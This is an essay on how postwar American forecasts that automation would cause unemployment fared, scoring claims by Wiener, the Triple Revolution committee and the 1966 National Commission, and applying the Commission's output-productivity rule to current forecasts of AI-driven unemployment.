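# How mid-century automation forecasts fared, and what they teach about AI and jobs

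## The postwar automation scare and how its forecasts can be scored

Between 1949 and 1966, Americans argued over how automatic machines and the first computers would affect employment. Mathematicians, economists, union presidents and Cabinet officers made forecasts, some with numbers and dates. Congress held hearings, paid for retraining and set up a national commission. Concern peaked when jobs were scarce, with unemployment reaching 7.1% in May 1961. By February 1966, when the commission published its report, the rate had fallen below 4% and the argument was nearly over.

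In current debates about AI and jobs, some people cite the postwar automation scare as proof that machines do not cause lasting unemployment, while others cite it as an early warning that nobody heeded. Both groups tend to leave out what the forecasters predicted, when they expected it to happen and what they thought would cause it.

### From Wiener's letter to the Commission's report

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In 1949 a leading corporation asked him whether it should go into servo-mechanisms, devices that measure their own output and correct it. He refused to help and on 13 August wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the auto workers' union. In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he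 warned that cheap computing machines connected to sensors would lead to factories without employees, and guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. He offered to support Reuther whether the union chose to build the machines itself and keep the profits or to press to have them suppressed.

Wiener made his warning public in 1950 with his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He repeated this in talks and added that a third world war would bring the machines into use sooner. Time's *Come the Revolution*, which covered one of the talks, noted that people had dismissed him as an alarmist.

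The word "automation" spread in the same years. John Diebold, a young business consultant, published *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* in 1952 and, according to The American Interest, gave the term its modern meaning. He meant the redesign of a whole factory, including its processes and sometimes its products, around machines that control themselves. Others used the word more narrowly, including a witness before Congress in 1955 who defined it as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". The members of Congress who heard him decided to use the word for almost any rapid technical advance, since it was not yet in standard dictionaries and seemed to mean something different to everyone. This loose usage still causes confusion, because the America of 1955 had little automation if only self-correcting machinery counts and a great deal under Congress's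 definition.

Those hearings, the first that Congress held on the subject, ran for nine days under Wright Patman, a Texas representative. The witnesses included Reuther, Diebold, the Secretary of Labor, a vice president of Ford and the president of General Electric. None of them, including the union leaders, opposed automation. Patman's subcommittee published its findings in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). The subcommittee's members worried most about a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. They expected displaced workers, especially middle-aged ones, to suffer, and they wanted employers to pay for retraining. But they asked for no new economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to keeping employment high. They noted that jobs were plentiful in 1955 and warned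 that a significant recession could make adjustment much more painful.

Two recessions followed, in 1957–58 and from April 1960 to February 1961, and people were alarmed by how little unemployment fell between them. The rate had been 2.9% in the boom of 1953 and 4.3% in the boom of 1957. In June 1959, after the first recession had ended, it was still 5.0%, and by May 1961 it had reached 7.1%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. In February 1961, when 5.4 million people were out of work, *Time* ran an article headlined "The Automation Jobless". The article acknowledged that nobody had separated the jobs lost to the slump from those lost to machines, but reported that many labour experts blamed automation.

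In his speech of 25 May 1961, famous for the promise to land on the moon, President Kennedy also proposed to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. Kremen's *MDTA*, a history published by the Department of Labor, describes the aim as helping workers left unemployed by automation and technological change. The *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) became law on 15 March 1962. Two months earlier, an advisory committee of business and union leaders had given Kennedy a report on automation. In *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962), he called the problem "as important as any we face".

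The idea of a national commission came from the Senate. The record of a July 1964 hearing in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) contains a resolution for a 25-member commission that Jacob Javits of New York had introduced a year earlier, along with three rival bills. After Kennedy's death Lyndon Johnson adopted the project, and on 9 March 1964 his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson 1964) asked Congress for a commission.

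Thirteen days later a group of academics, writers and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden, sent Johnson a far more radical document. Their memorandum described three "revolutions", in weapons, human rights and production. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) gave most of its space to production, and argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery, was breaking the link between jobs and income. Its members praised the spirit behind the proposed commission but thought such measures were bound to fall short. A White House lawyer sent a polite reply. Johnson had asked for the Commission before he received the memorandum, so it was not a response to it.

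Johnson signed *Public Law 88-444* on 19 August 1964. It created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with fourteen members from outside government, a budget of up to a million dollars and a deadline of 1 January 1966. At least four members had to come from labour and management, with equal numbers from each. The economist Howard Bowen chaired the commission. Its members included three union presidents, Reuther, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, John I. Snyder of U.S. Industries and Philip Sporn, who had run a large electric utility. The economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, also served. The other members were Benjamin Aaron,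 Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and Robert Ryan. Reuther, Beirne and Snyder had all testified in 1955. When Snyder died in April 1965, Johnson appointed Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM sold them.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Unemployment had fallen from 5.1% when Congress passed the law to 4.0% as the members finished writing. They rejected both the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete and the complacent view that technology raised no serious social problem. They concluded that technical change had sped up in recent decades without any sharp break, and they expected none in the next ten years. The three union presidents, with Hoffman and Young, complained in a printed comment that the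 report lacked urgency, while Sporn and Haggerty complained that it gave too little credit to technology. By then, few people were paying attention. According to The American Interest, the debate ended almost instantly because the Vietnam War was pushing unemployment down further and had driven automation off the front pages.

### Who expected what

Most of the forecasters fall into one of three camps. The Triple Revolution memorandum predicted that work itself would run out, because machines would need less and less human help. In 1965 the economist Robert Heilbroner similarly described human labour as "gradually rendered redundant".

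Structuralists expected unskilled workers to be shut out of jobs while employers competed for educated ones. W. Willard Wirtz, Secretary of Labor under Kennedy and Johnson, feared that people without the right skills would be permanently excluded from work. Ben Seligman, a union research director, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

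Expansionists blamed unemployment on weak demand. They argued that total spending had grown too slowly to employ a growing workforce whose output per hour was also rising, and that the government could fix this with its budget. The Commission agreed with them.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, fit none of these camps because he expected both full employment and machines that could soon do any work a person can do.

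The camps overlapped. The Triple Revolution memorandum quotes Wirtz at length and with approval, and Seligman signed it. According to The American Interest, Reuther began squarely between the structuralists and the expansionists and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs disappeared. Scoring particular statements is therefore safer than scoring camps, since one person could be right about coal towns and wrong about the national unemployment rate.

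### How to score a forecast

A forecast has up to five parts: a claim about what will happen, how much of it will happen, the date by which it will happen, the condition that must hold for the forecast to apply, and the mechanism that the forecaster thinks will bring it about. Many forecasts from these years lack two or three of these parts.

In his letter to Reuther, Wiener gave a time scale of ten to twenty years, so the crisis should have arrived between 1959 and 1969. He also gave a much shorter limit of two years if war drained workers from industry, and that forecast needs a separate check. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, compares Wiener's warning with later unemployment figures and finds it naive. In the comments below the essay, readers objected that the revolution he described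 had not happened yet and that he seemed to have given no time scale, which would have made the forecast impossible to disprove.

The reason matters because the same reasoning comes back with new machines. A forecaster who reached the correct answer by a faulty route offers no support to someone who now takes that route again. Five verdicts cover the cases:

| Verdict | When a forecast earns it |
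|---|---|
| Right | The outcome came about in roughly the stated amount, by the stated date and for the stated reason |
| Right but late | The outcome came about, but after the stated date |
| Wrong | The date passed, with any condition met, and the outcome did not come about |
| Right for a reason that failed | The outcome came about, but something other than the forecaster's mechanism produced it |
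| Too vague to score | The forecaster named no outcome that anyone could check, or set no limit of time |

A conditional forecast gets no score if its condition never arose. A forecast that combines several claims gets a separate score for each.

Kennedy's best-known remark on automation is good practice for scoring forecasts, but it is too vague to score. At a news conference on 14 February 1962, a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year and asked how urgent the problem was. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, ended his answer by calling full employment the major domestic challenge of the sixties "at a time when automation, of course, is replacing men". Later writers like to quote this sentence, but in it Kennedy described only the present. He did not predict whether the replaced men would find other work, or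 how many would not.

Kennedy went on to say that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years, for both displaced workers and newcomers to the labour market. This part of his answer is easier to score because it gives a number and a period, though it describes a need and does not predict that anyone would meet it. Twenty-five thousand a week comes to 1.3 million a year, which would not cover the reporter's 1.8 million displaced workers even if nobody new came looking for a job. The two figures must measure different things, and Kennedy did not explain what each one covered.

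Kennedy then forecast that if the economy moved forward it could absorb the 1.8 million, though particular industries such as steel and coal might still suffer. This forecast can be checked, at least for the few years that followed. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress put output growth at slightly more than 4.5% a year from the end of 1960, while unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Growth brought unemployment down, as Kennedy had said it could, so his forecast was right for the national total.

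Reassuring statements need the same treatment. In 1955 President Eisenhower dismissed the fears, saying they had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless" (quoted in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past technology scares). He cited the past record but gave no quantity, date or condition. Only a catastrophe could have shown his statement to be wrong in the next ten years, so it gets the same verdict as Kennedy's closing phrase.

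### Three traps

Spectacularly wrong forecasts are quoted more often than dull ones that proved right. Many articles repeat Wiener's "pleasant joke". Hardly anyone repeats the Commission's expectation that output per hour would grow, over the next decade, not much faster than the 2.8% a year of the postwar period, or its remark that most inventions likely to matter economically by 1976 were already in commercial development. Both were specific enough that they could have been proved wrong. The Pessimists Archive list of scares, which runs decade by decade from the 1920s, shows that alarm recurs. It cannot show how often forecasters were wrong, because it collects alarms rather than forecasts in general. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* does better on this point, because it covers some forecasters who were right as well as the many clever people who were mistaken. One who was right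 is Bell, who in 1956 called the idea of unattended factories and a jobless population silly, and in the same book expected that many older workers would struggle to find suitable jobs again.

A second trap is that a forecast of mass unemployment can look foolish because it prompted the policies that prevented the unemployment. Defenders of the pessimists can make this argument about the 1960s. It should be tested by asking whether the warnings influenced policymakers and whether the resulting policies prevented mass unemployment.

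The training act of 1962 passes the first step easily, since Kennedy cited automation when he proposed it. It does poorly on the second, because several hundred thousand trainees over four years could not account for much of the fall in unemployment, which had stood at 5.4 million. The tax cut of early 1964 does well on the second step but poorly on the first. The Commission credited the cut, along with other fiscal measures, with most of the improvement, but its supporters were largely expansionists, who did not think machines were the cause of unemployment. Worry about automation may deserve some credit for adding to the general pressure to reduce unemployment, but much less than the argument needs.

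The Triple Revolution memorandum made a conditional forecast, which can be judged because its condition was met. It told President Johnson that without policies such as those it proposed, the nation would be thrown into "unprecedented economic and social disorder". The government never adopted the central proposal, an adequate income for everyone as a matter of right. The memorandum said drastic measures would be needed "in the very near future", which is loose but cannot be stretched to mean decades.

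A last problem is that some quotations have the wrong date or no source that anyone can find. Simon's line that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is dated to 1956 in The American Interest, while other writers usually cite a 1965 book by Simon. The deadline is therefore either 1976 or 1985, a gap that can change whether a forecast counts as correct. Bailey's *Were the Luddites right?* dates Wiener's letter to 1948, a year early. Even the original documents disagree. The White House reply to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution refers to a letter of 19 March, but the letter the committee printed is dated 22 March.

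The same memorandum reports that Wirtz "has recently stated" that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. It cites no speech or date and does not explain how anyone could have measured this. Writers have often repeated the comparison, and it sounds like a finding from the Department of Labor. But until someone traces it to a document that describes a method, it is only a remark that a committee attributed to a politician.

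## Displacement and mass unemployment

A firm that installs a machine to do a worker's job displaces that worker. National unemployment may then rise, fall or stay the same, because it also depends on how many people other employers hire. Several of the best-known forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s described displacement fairly accurately but went wrong when they treated it as the change in national unemployment.

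Millions of workers can be displaced in a year without mass unemployment. In 1964 total employment grew and the unemployment rate fell. According to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, an average of 3.9 million Americans were out of work that year, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point. Between a third and a half of those 14.1 million, or roughly five to seven million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Machines were only one cause of these losses. Others were changes in customers' tastes, employers moving in search of lower wages, and firms losing business to competitors.

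The Commission concluded that technology helped to determine which workers, industries and towns suffered unemployment, while total spending determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. It summed this up by saying that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". That holds only if spending keeps pace with what the economy can produce, and in its next sentence the Commission called ensuring this a permanent duty of government.

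### Wiener's crisis

In his 1949 letter to Reuther, Wiener went from predicting factories without employees to predicting disastrous unemployment in two sentences. He explained his reasoning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), arguing that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept a slave's conditions. He based his comparison with the 1930s on this argument.

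Wiener's point about slave labour is plausible for workers whose jobs a machine can do. Their wages fall or they lose their jobs. But cheaper production benefits customers through lower prices or owners through higher profits, and what they do with the money affects how many people other firms employ. Wiener said little about this. He expected manufacturers to rush in, take a quick profit and get out before a crash. He thought the crash might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines, but he did not explain how it would spread.

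His own account also left out much of the economy. He expected machines to take over clerical work and repetitive factory work, but not work in corner groceries or garages, where the business was too small or the work too varied to justify the cost. He thought farm labourers had some protection too. Groceries, garages and farms could have hired some of the workers that factories let go.

The revised edition of 1954 is more cautious than the famous line about the "pleasant joke" suggests. Wiener described the trouble there as a transitional period, admitted that its timing was an economic question on which he was no expert, and reported that two meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic. He also applied his estimate of ten to twenty years to the new tools coming into their own, whereas in the letter he had applied it to the crisis itself.

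The letter's peacetime forecast was wrong. Between 1959 and 1969, when it should have come true, unemployment never rose above the 7.1% of May 1961, compared with roughly a quarter of the workforce at the worst point of the 1930s. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, the text of a 1965 lecture, puts the number of civilian jobholders at 59 million in 1949 and 71 million by 1965.

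Wiener's wartime forecast can't be scored because its condition was never met. He expected unemployment to surge within two years if a war made it urgent to replace workers with machines, and in the book he described a war against a major power like Russia. The Korean War began ten months after he wrote to Reuther and took some two million more men into the armed forces, but it did not lead to a crash programme of automatic factories. Unemployment fell to about 3% and stayed there until the war was over.

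### The Triple Revolution committee's argument

Unlike Wiener, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution made spending central to its argument. It reasoned that most people get the money to buy goods from a job, and that those who lose their jobs to machines fall back on small benefits and become "minimum consumers". They buy less, so factories make less, and other workers lose their jobs and cut their spending too. Factories and workers then sit idle at the same time, as the committee said they had for the previous six years.

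The committee knew the standard reply that there was no shortage of things worth producing. The country needed schools, roads and clean water, much of the world was poor, and the government could raise spending as much as necessary. The committee agreed that the needs were real and that the new machines could meet them, but denied that the existing system could turn needs into purchasing power while income depended on having a job. Part of its case was political, since Congress had been slow to pass even modest measures.

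The committee thought that military and space spending was holding employment up. These programmes absorbed about a tenth of national output, directly employed six to eight million people, and indirectly supported at least as many other jobs. The committee wrote that unemployment would be several times higher without this spending, and noted that the government had begun to close bases and shipyards.

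The committee also estimated that output had to rise by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by a further $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. The $30 billion was about 5% of an economy of roughly $600 billion. The Commission's members, who rejected the memorandum's outlook, later put the necessary growth at a little over 4% before inflation. The two groups nearly agreed on how much growth the country needed but disagreed about whether it could achieve it. The committee wrote that this task would become "more difficult each year".

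Most of the argument up to that point is ordinary economics. If people without wages buy less and so cost other people their jobs, then putting more money into people's hands should create jobs. The committee relied on this when it proposed public works and estimated that each billion dollars would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. But its conclusion also required new spending to go mostly to machines. Two signers, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, said this in a footnote. They thought that machines would fill any new openings in conventional work, and that the proposed public works therefore belonged to an age that was ending.

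As evidence for that step, the committee said the economy had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, well over half of them in the public sector, and that private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". It did not explain how it had separated those 200,000 from jobs that depended on government orders. A bigger problem is that the period starts at the top of a boom and takes in two recessions, so too little spending could also explain the weak private hiring.

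The committee used them to forecast that the private sector would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years" if cybernation proved as effective in services as many authorities expected. The members clearly shared that expectation, so it is fair to judge the condition and the forecast together.

### Forty thousand jobs a week

John I. Snyder of U.S. Industries was the best-known source for an estimate of displacement. *Looking to the Future* (1964), an article in the Pacific Tribune, a Communist newspaper in Vancouver, reported that he had repeated an earlier estimate that automation was eliminating 40,000 jobs a week in the United States. The figure circulated widely, as did the objection that it had no basis. In *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a report for the Detroit Free Press, Robinson (1965) wrote that Snyder had no meaningful statistics to support it, and that Labor Secretary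 Wirtz had none to support his claim that automation created more jobs than it destroyed. Daniel Bell told Robinson, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it."

Forty thousand jobs a week is about 2.1 million a year. By early 1965, Labor Department economists were explaining that 1.5 to 2 million jobs did disappear each year, but for all kinds of reasons, including bankruptcies, worn-out factories and customers switching to another breakfast cereal. The reporter who questioned Kennedy in 1962 had cited 1.8 million, which is in that range. Robinson reported that 2.5 to 3.5 million new jobs appeared each year over the same period. The loss figures are gross counts, which don't subtract jobs gained. The net change in 1964 was a gain of about 1.5 million jobs.

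Simple arithmetic can produce a total close to Snyder's without any information about automation. In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, Bell took a labour force of 70 million whose output per hour was rising by 3% a year and calculated that the economy needed two million new jobs a year just to offset the rise in efficiency. That rise could have any cause, including better schooling or the movement of workers off poor farms.

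Estimates for factories alone were far smaller than Snyder's. In Commentary, Seligman cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. This is consistent with the average loss of 187,000 a year that, according to Robinson, the Labor Department's economists estimated for the 1950s. Snyder's figure is eleven times that average. It covers the whole economy, but it is hard to see where outside factories automation could have been happening on such a scale.

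Snyder was right about "silent firings", his term for the workers a firm would have hired if it had not bought a machine. A count of layoffs misses them. Bell accepted that this happened. Banks and telephone companies were growing, so their new equipment threw few people out of work, but they hired fewer people than they would have otherwise. The federal government was in the same position. A survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. Of these, 77% moved to other jobs at the same level and no more than 2%, about thirty people, became unemployed.

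Nobody can count silent firings without guessing how much a firm would have produced by the old method. Bell remarked that without the dial telephone, the industry would need every woman in the United States as an operator. By Snyder's definition, nearly all of them would count as silently fired, but a telephone service that needed so many operators would have been far too expensive for most people to use.

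Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week was about right as a count of jobs that disappeared for any reason, but it is too vague to score as a count of jobs destroyed by automation, because he is not known to have said how he arrived at it. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* (2018), an essay from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, quotes his 1963 testimony to the Senate that it was "entirely possible" that part of society would be permanently unemployed. That forecast is also too vague to score, because he did not say how large a part or when.

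### The Commission's rule

The Commission's members offered a way of getting from displacement to the national total. Suppose that each worker produces 3% more this year than last, and that 1% more people want to work. If the country buys only 3% more goods and services, last year's workers can supply all of them and the newcomers will find no jobs. Output has to grow by about 4% to keep the unemployment rate steady. If people also work slightly shorter hours, the economy needs a little less growth, because the same work takes more people. In symbols, with everything in per cent a year:

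change in unemployment rate ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in hours − output growth

The years from 1953 to 1960 are a good test of the rule because unemployment rose so much. Output grew by 2.4% a year and the labour force by 1.5%. The Commission calculated that output growth only 0.4 points higher, or 2.8%, would have stopped unemployment from rising, which implies that productivity growth less the fall in hours was about 1.3%. A shortfall of 0.4 points a year for seven years adds up to 2.8 points. Added to the 1953 unemployment rate of 2.9%, that gives 5.7% for 1960, compared with the Commission's figure of 5.6%.

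This match is less impressive than it looks because the rule is nearly true by definition. The rule does not explain why output grew slowly, and it can mislead when used with long-run averages. Over the whole postwar period, output per hour grew by 2.8% a year and hours fell by 0.3% or 0.4% a year. If those averages replace the actual figures for 1953 to 1960, the rule gives an unemployment rate of nearly 14% in 1960. The actual rate was far lower because productivity growth slowed when sales were weak. Firms with idle capacity have less reason to buy new equipment, and they keep some workers on with too little to do.

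That connection weakens the case that machines caused the unemployment of the late 1950s, because it implies that unemployment rose when productivity was growing slowly and fell when productivity growth sped up. From 1960 to 1965 output grew by about 4.6% a year and unemployment fell by 1.5 points, or 0.3 points a year, so output growth of about 4.3% a year would have held unemployment steady. If the labour force was still growing by about 1.5% a year, output per worker was rising by about 2.8% a year, roughly twice as fast as in the previous seven years.

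The Commission noted that a country could in principle reduce unemployment by slowing productivity, shrinking the labour force, cutting hours or raising output. It called slowing productivity "utterly self-defeating" because it would hold down wages and living standards. It blamed "passive public policy" for the high unemployment that had led Congress to create the Commission.

Their own forecast using the rule was less accurate. They expected output per hour to grow at about its postwar rate and the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year, and concluded that output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Output growth averaged about 3.6% a year from 1967 to 1969, yet unemployment fell slightly, so the 4% figure was too pessimistic for those years.

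### The tax cut and the war

In February 1964 Johnson signed a large income tax cut, which the expansionists expected to reduce unemployment. The Ad Hoc Committee's argument implied that such measures would fail, so the tax cut was an unusually direct test of a claim about technology and jobs.

These are the official yearly averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The private job counts cover company payrolls, so they leave out farm workers and the self-employed.

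| Year | Unemployment rate | Private jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 47 |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 49 |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 51 |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 53 |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 54 |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 56 |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 58 |

Private employers added about eleven million jobs in six years. The committee was wrong to claim that they would add no significant number, and that raising demand would get harder each year. Robinson also recalled predictions from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10% in 1965. He did not name the forecasters, but any such prediction was more than five points too high.

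The obvious objection is that the Vietnam War kept employment up. War orders created jobs, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. The committee has some grounds for this objection, because it had said that military spending was supporting employment and had expected that support to weaken.

Unemployment had already fallen from 5.4% at the time of the tax cut to 4.4% in July 1965, when Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam to 125,000. Roughly half of the decline to 1969 therefore came before the main build-up. The other half is much harder to credit to the tax cut alone. The Commission, reporting in February 1966, expected the war to push unemployment lower and warned the country not to be lulled by "a short-run need for increased defense expenditures".

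The military draft can explain only some of that second half. The armed forces grew by about 900,000 between 1965 and 1968, when the civilian labour force was nearly 80 million. If all those recruits would otherwise have been unemployed, an assumption that is plainly too strong, the unemployment rate would have been about one percentage point higher.

Wartime military spending weakens the committee's argument more than its critics'. This spending, which the committee had described as a prop to employment, was about 8.5% of national output in 1964. At its wartime peak in 1968 it was only a little over 9%, yet unemployment was nearly two points lower. Military orders are also a form of demand, and if machines had needed almost no human help, a large increase in orders would not have reduced unemployment. In his August 1965 essay, before the war had much effect on the economy, Bell quoted an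 economist who asked whether anyone believed that unemployment would survive another war like Korea.

The committee was wrong that unemployment would multiply unless a tenth of output went to weapons and space. By 2000, military spending had fallen to about 3% of output, and unemployment was 4.0%.

The expansionists were not entirely right either. Inflation rose from below 2% in 1965 to above 5% in 1969, so some of the demand that brought unemployment down to 3.5% was more than the economy could supply at stable prices. The low unemployment of the late 1960s therefore overstates what spending could achieve permanently.

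### Unemployment since 1969

American unemployment has risen sharply several times since then, with the yearly average reaching 8.5% in 1975, 9.7% in 1982, 9.6% in 2010 and 8.1% in 2020. The rate fell again in good times, to 4.0% in 2000, 3.7% in 2019 and 3.6% in 2022 and 2023. In 2018, when the rate was just above 4%, ITIF took this as proof that automation does not raise unemployment.

That is a fair reading of the whole period, but for some years the record looked much worse. The lowest unemployment rate in each boom rose from 3.5% in 1969 to 4.9% in 1973 and 5.8% in 1979, much as it had risen in the 1950s. In 1982, an observer could have concluded that Wiener's forecast was early rather than wrong. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* found a slight rise in unemployment between the 1950s and later decades and suggested that jobs moving abroad might explain it. The low rates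 reached in 2000, 2019 and 2022 leave little of that rise to explain.

The timing of the peaks also counts against a technological explanation. The worst followed a deliberate squeeze on credit to stop inflation in the early 1980s, a banking crisis in 2008 and a pandemic in 2020. None followed a surge in productivity. In 2009 output fell by about 2.5% and the yearly unemployment rate rose from 5.8% to 9.3%. Under the Commission's rule, most of the increase came from the fall in output.

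Pessimists kept making forecasts, at least one of them with a time frame. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1983 that machines would gradually take many people's jobs over the next 30 to 40 years, "creating massive problems of unemployment and dislocation" (quoted by ITIF). That period ended in 2023, when unemployment was 3.6%. He was wrong about unemployment but may have been right about dislocation, which the national rate does not measure.

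All of this concerns the official unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have given up looking for work, as the Ad Hoc Committee complained in 1964. That complaint is stronger for particular groups than for the country as a whole, because total employment also rose in the 1960s.

### What 10% unemployment from AI would take

Ten per cent unemployment is a natural threshold for current forecasts, because Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that the rate could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The Commission's rule shows how fast productivity and output would have to grow for US unemployment to reach that range.

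Suppose that unemployment starts at 4.5% (it was 4.4% in September 2025), the labour force grows by 0.5% a year, and hours per worker stay the same. For unemployment to reach 10% in five years, the employed share of the labour force must fall from 95.5% to 90%, a drop of nearly 6%, or about 1.2% a year. Because the labour force is growing by 0.5% a year, the number of people in work must shrink by about 0.7% a year. Productivity must therefore grow about 0.7 points faster than output in each of the five years.

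| Time to reach 10% | Productivity must outgrow output by | Productivity growth needed if output grows 2% a year | If output grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 points a year | 4.5% a year | 6.5% a year |
| 5 years | 0.7 points a year | 2.7% a year | 4.7% a year |
| 10 years | 0.1 points a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |

If output grows at 2% a year, unemployment could reach 10% within five years with productivity growing only about as fast as it did in the United States from 1947 to 1965. Output growth kept pace with productivity in that period, which ended with unemployment near 4%. A forecaster who predicts 10% unemployment therefore has to show more than that AI will make workers much more productive or do a large share of their tasks. The forecaster also has to explain why spending would fail to keep up.

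The Triple Revolution committee gave what is still the best reason why automation could cause mass unemployment. If the income from new machines goes to people who spend little of it, while people who lose wages cut their spending sharply, total demand can fall short of what the economy can produce. This did not happen in the 1960s, when wages rose and the government cut taxes. It could happen with AI if profits went to a few firms and owners, and those firms did not spend the money on new buildings, equipment or staff. Heavy spending on data centres raises demand while it lasts, although much of it may go to suppliers abroad.

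The productivity slowdown that limited job losses in the 1950s may also be weaker this time. Firms with idle plants had little reason to buy more machinery. Today, a firm with falling sales may be quicker to adopt AI software, because it needs no new factory and cuts the wage bill at once. If so, productivity could keep growing through a slump, and unemployment would rise faster than it did after 1953. There has not yet been a recession in which to test this properly with current AI systems.

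How quickly the government responds then matters. Kennedy asked Congress for the tax cut in January 1963, and it became law thirteen months later, after several years of high unemployment. Central banks can act faster by cutting interest rates, though they have less room to cut when rates are near zero, as they were after 2008. On the two-year path in the table, unemployment would rise by almost three percentage points in a year, so a delay like the one in 1963 would take up about half of the two years.

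Counts of jobs that AI has eliminated cannot answer these questions alone, because they are gross counts, like Snyder's, and leave out hiring. In an ordinary month of 2025, American employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people for all reasons and hired about five million. The tens of thousands of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are serious for the people concerned but barely visible in totals of that size. Snyder's "silent firings", the workers who are never hired, are probably more useful to track, since firms that use AI may simply stop recruiting. These would show up first as fewer vacancies and longer searches for people entering the labour market. They would raise the national unemployment rate only later, if spending failed to create other openings.

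## Which occupations and industries shrank

Farming and coal mining kept losing workers in the late 1960s, even as unemployment fell below 4%. New machines and methods were saving labour in nearly every industry, so that alone cannot explain why a few industries shrank while most grew. An industry adds workers only when its output grows faster than its productivity, the same rule that the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress applied to the whole economy. Output per hour in the private economy rose by 81% between 1947 and 1965, so an industry with average productivity growth had to produce 81% more in 1965 than in 1947 to need the same hours of work.

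### Why automating a task need not shrink an occupation

An occupation consists of several tasks, and a new machine usually takes over only some of them. If it takes over the tasks that fill half of a worker's day, the worker can spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks and produce twice as much. The occupation then shrinks only if customers buy less than twice as much as before.

How much customers buy depends partly on price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. In a trade with 1,000 workers who each make 100 units a year, a machine might double each worker's output to 200. If wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price halves.

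| | Weak response (elasticity 0.5) | Strong response (elasticity 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold before | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Units sold after the price halves | 141,000 | 283,000 |
| Workers needed at 200 units each | 707 | 1,414 |

The same machine cuts employment in the first trade by 29% and raises it in the second by 41%. In general, if output per worker is multiplied by *g* and the price falls in the same proportion, employment is multiplied by *g* to the power (elasticity of demand − 1). Employment doesn't change when the elasticity is 1.

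The assumption about costs matters a good deal. If wages make up only 40% of the price, halving the labour lowers the price by 20%. Even with the strong response, sales then rise by only 40%, and the trade shrinks to about 700 workers. Keeping all 1,000 would require a price elasticity above 3. A firm that keeps the saving as profit gets no extra sales from it. But population and incomes usually grow, which raises sales at any price.

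An industry's elasticity of demand can also change. In *Automation and Jobs*, James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to explain why employment in these industries grew along with productivity for a century or more and then fell. He argues that people bought far more of these goods when they first became cheap, but that once buyers had about as much as they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little and each gain in productivity reduced employment. A long record of job growth under automation is therefore weak evidence that an industry will keep adding jobs.

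### What the government expected for 1975

The best-documented occupational forecast of the period is the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics prepared for the Commission. The Bureau's economists projected employment in each industry, estimated each occupation's share of that employment, and added up each occupation's total across industries. They adjusted the shares for new technology they could already identify. At the Commission's request, they also assumed that the government would keep demand growing and that unemployment would be 3% in 1975.

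| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 70.4 million | 88.7 million | 84.8 million |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| White-collar share of employment | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar share | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
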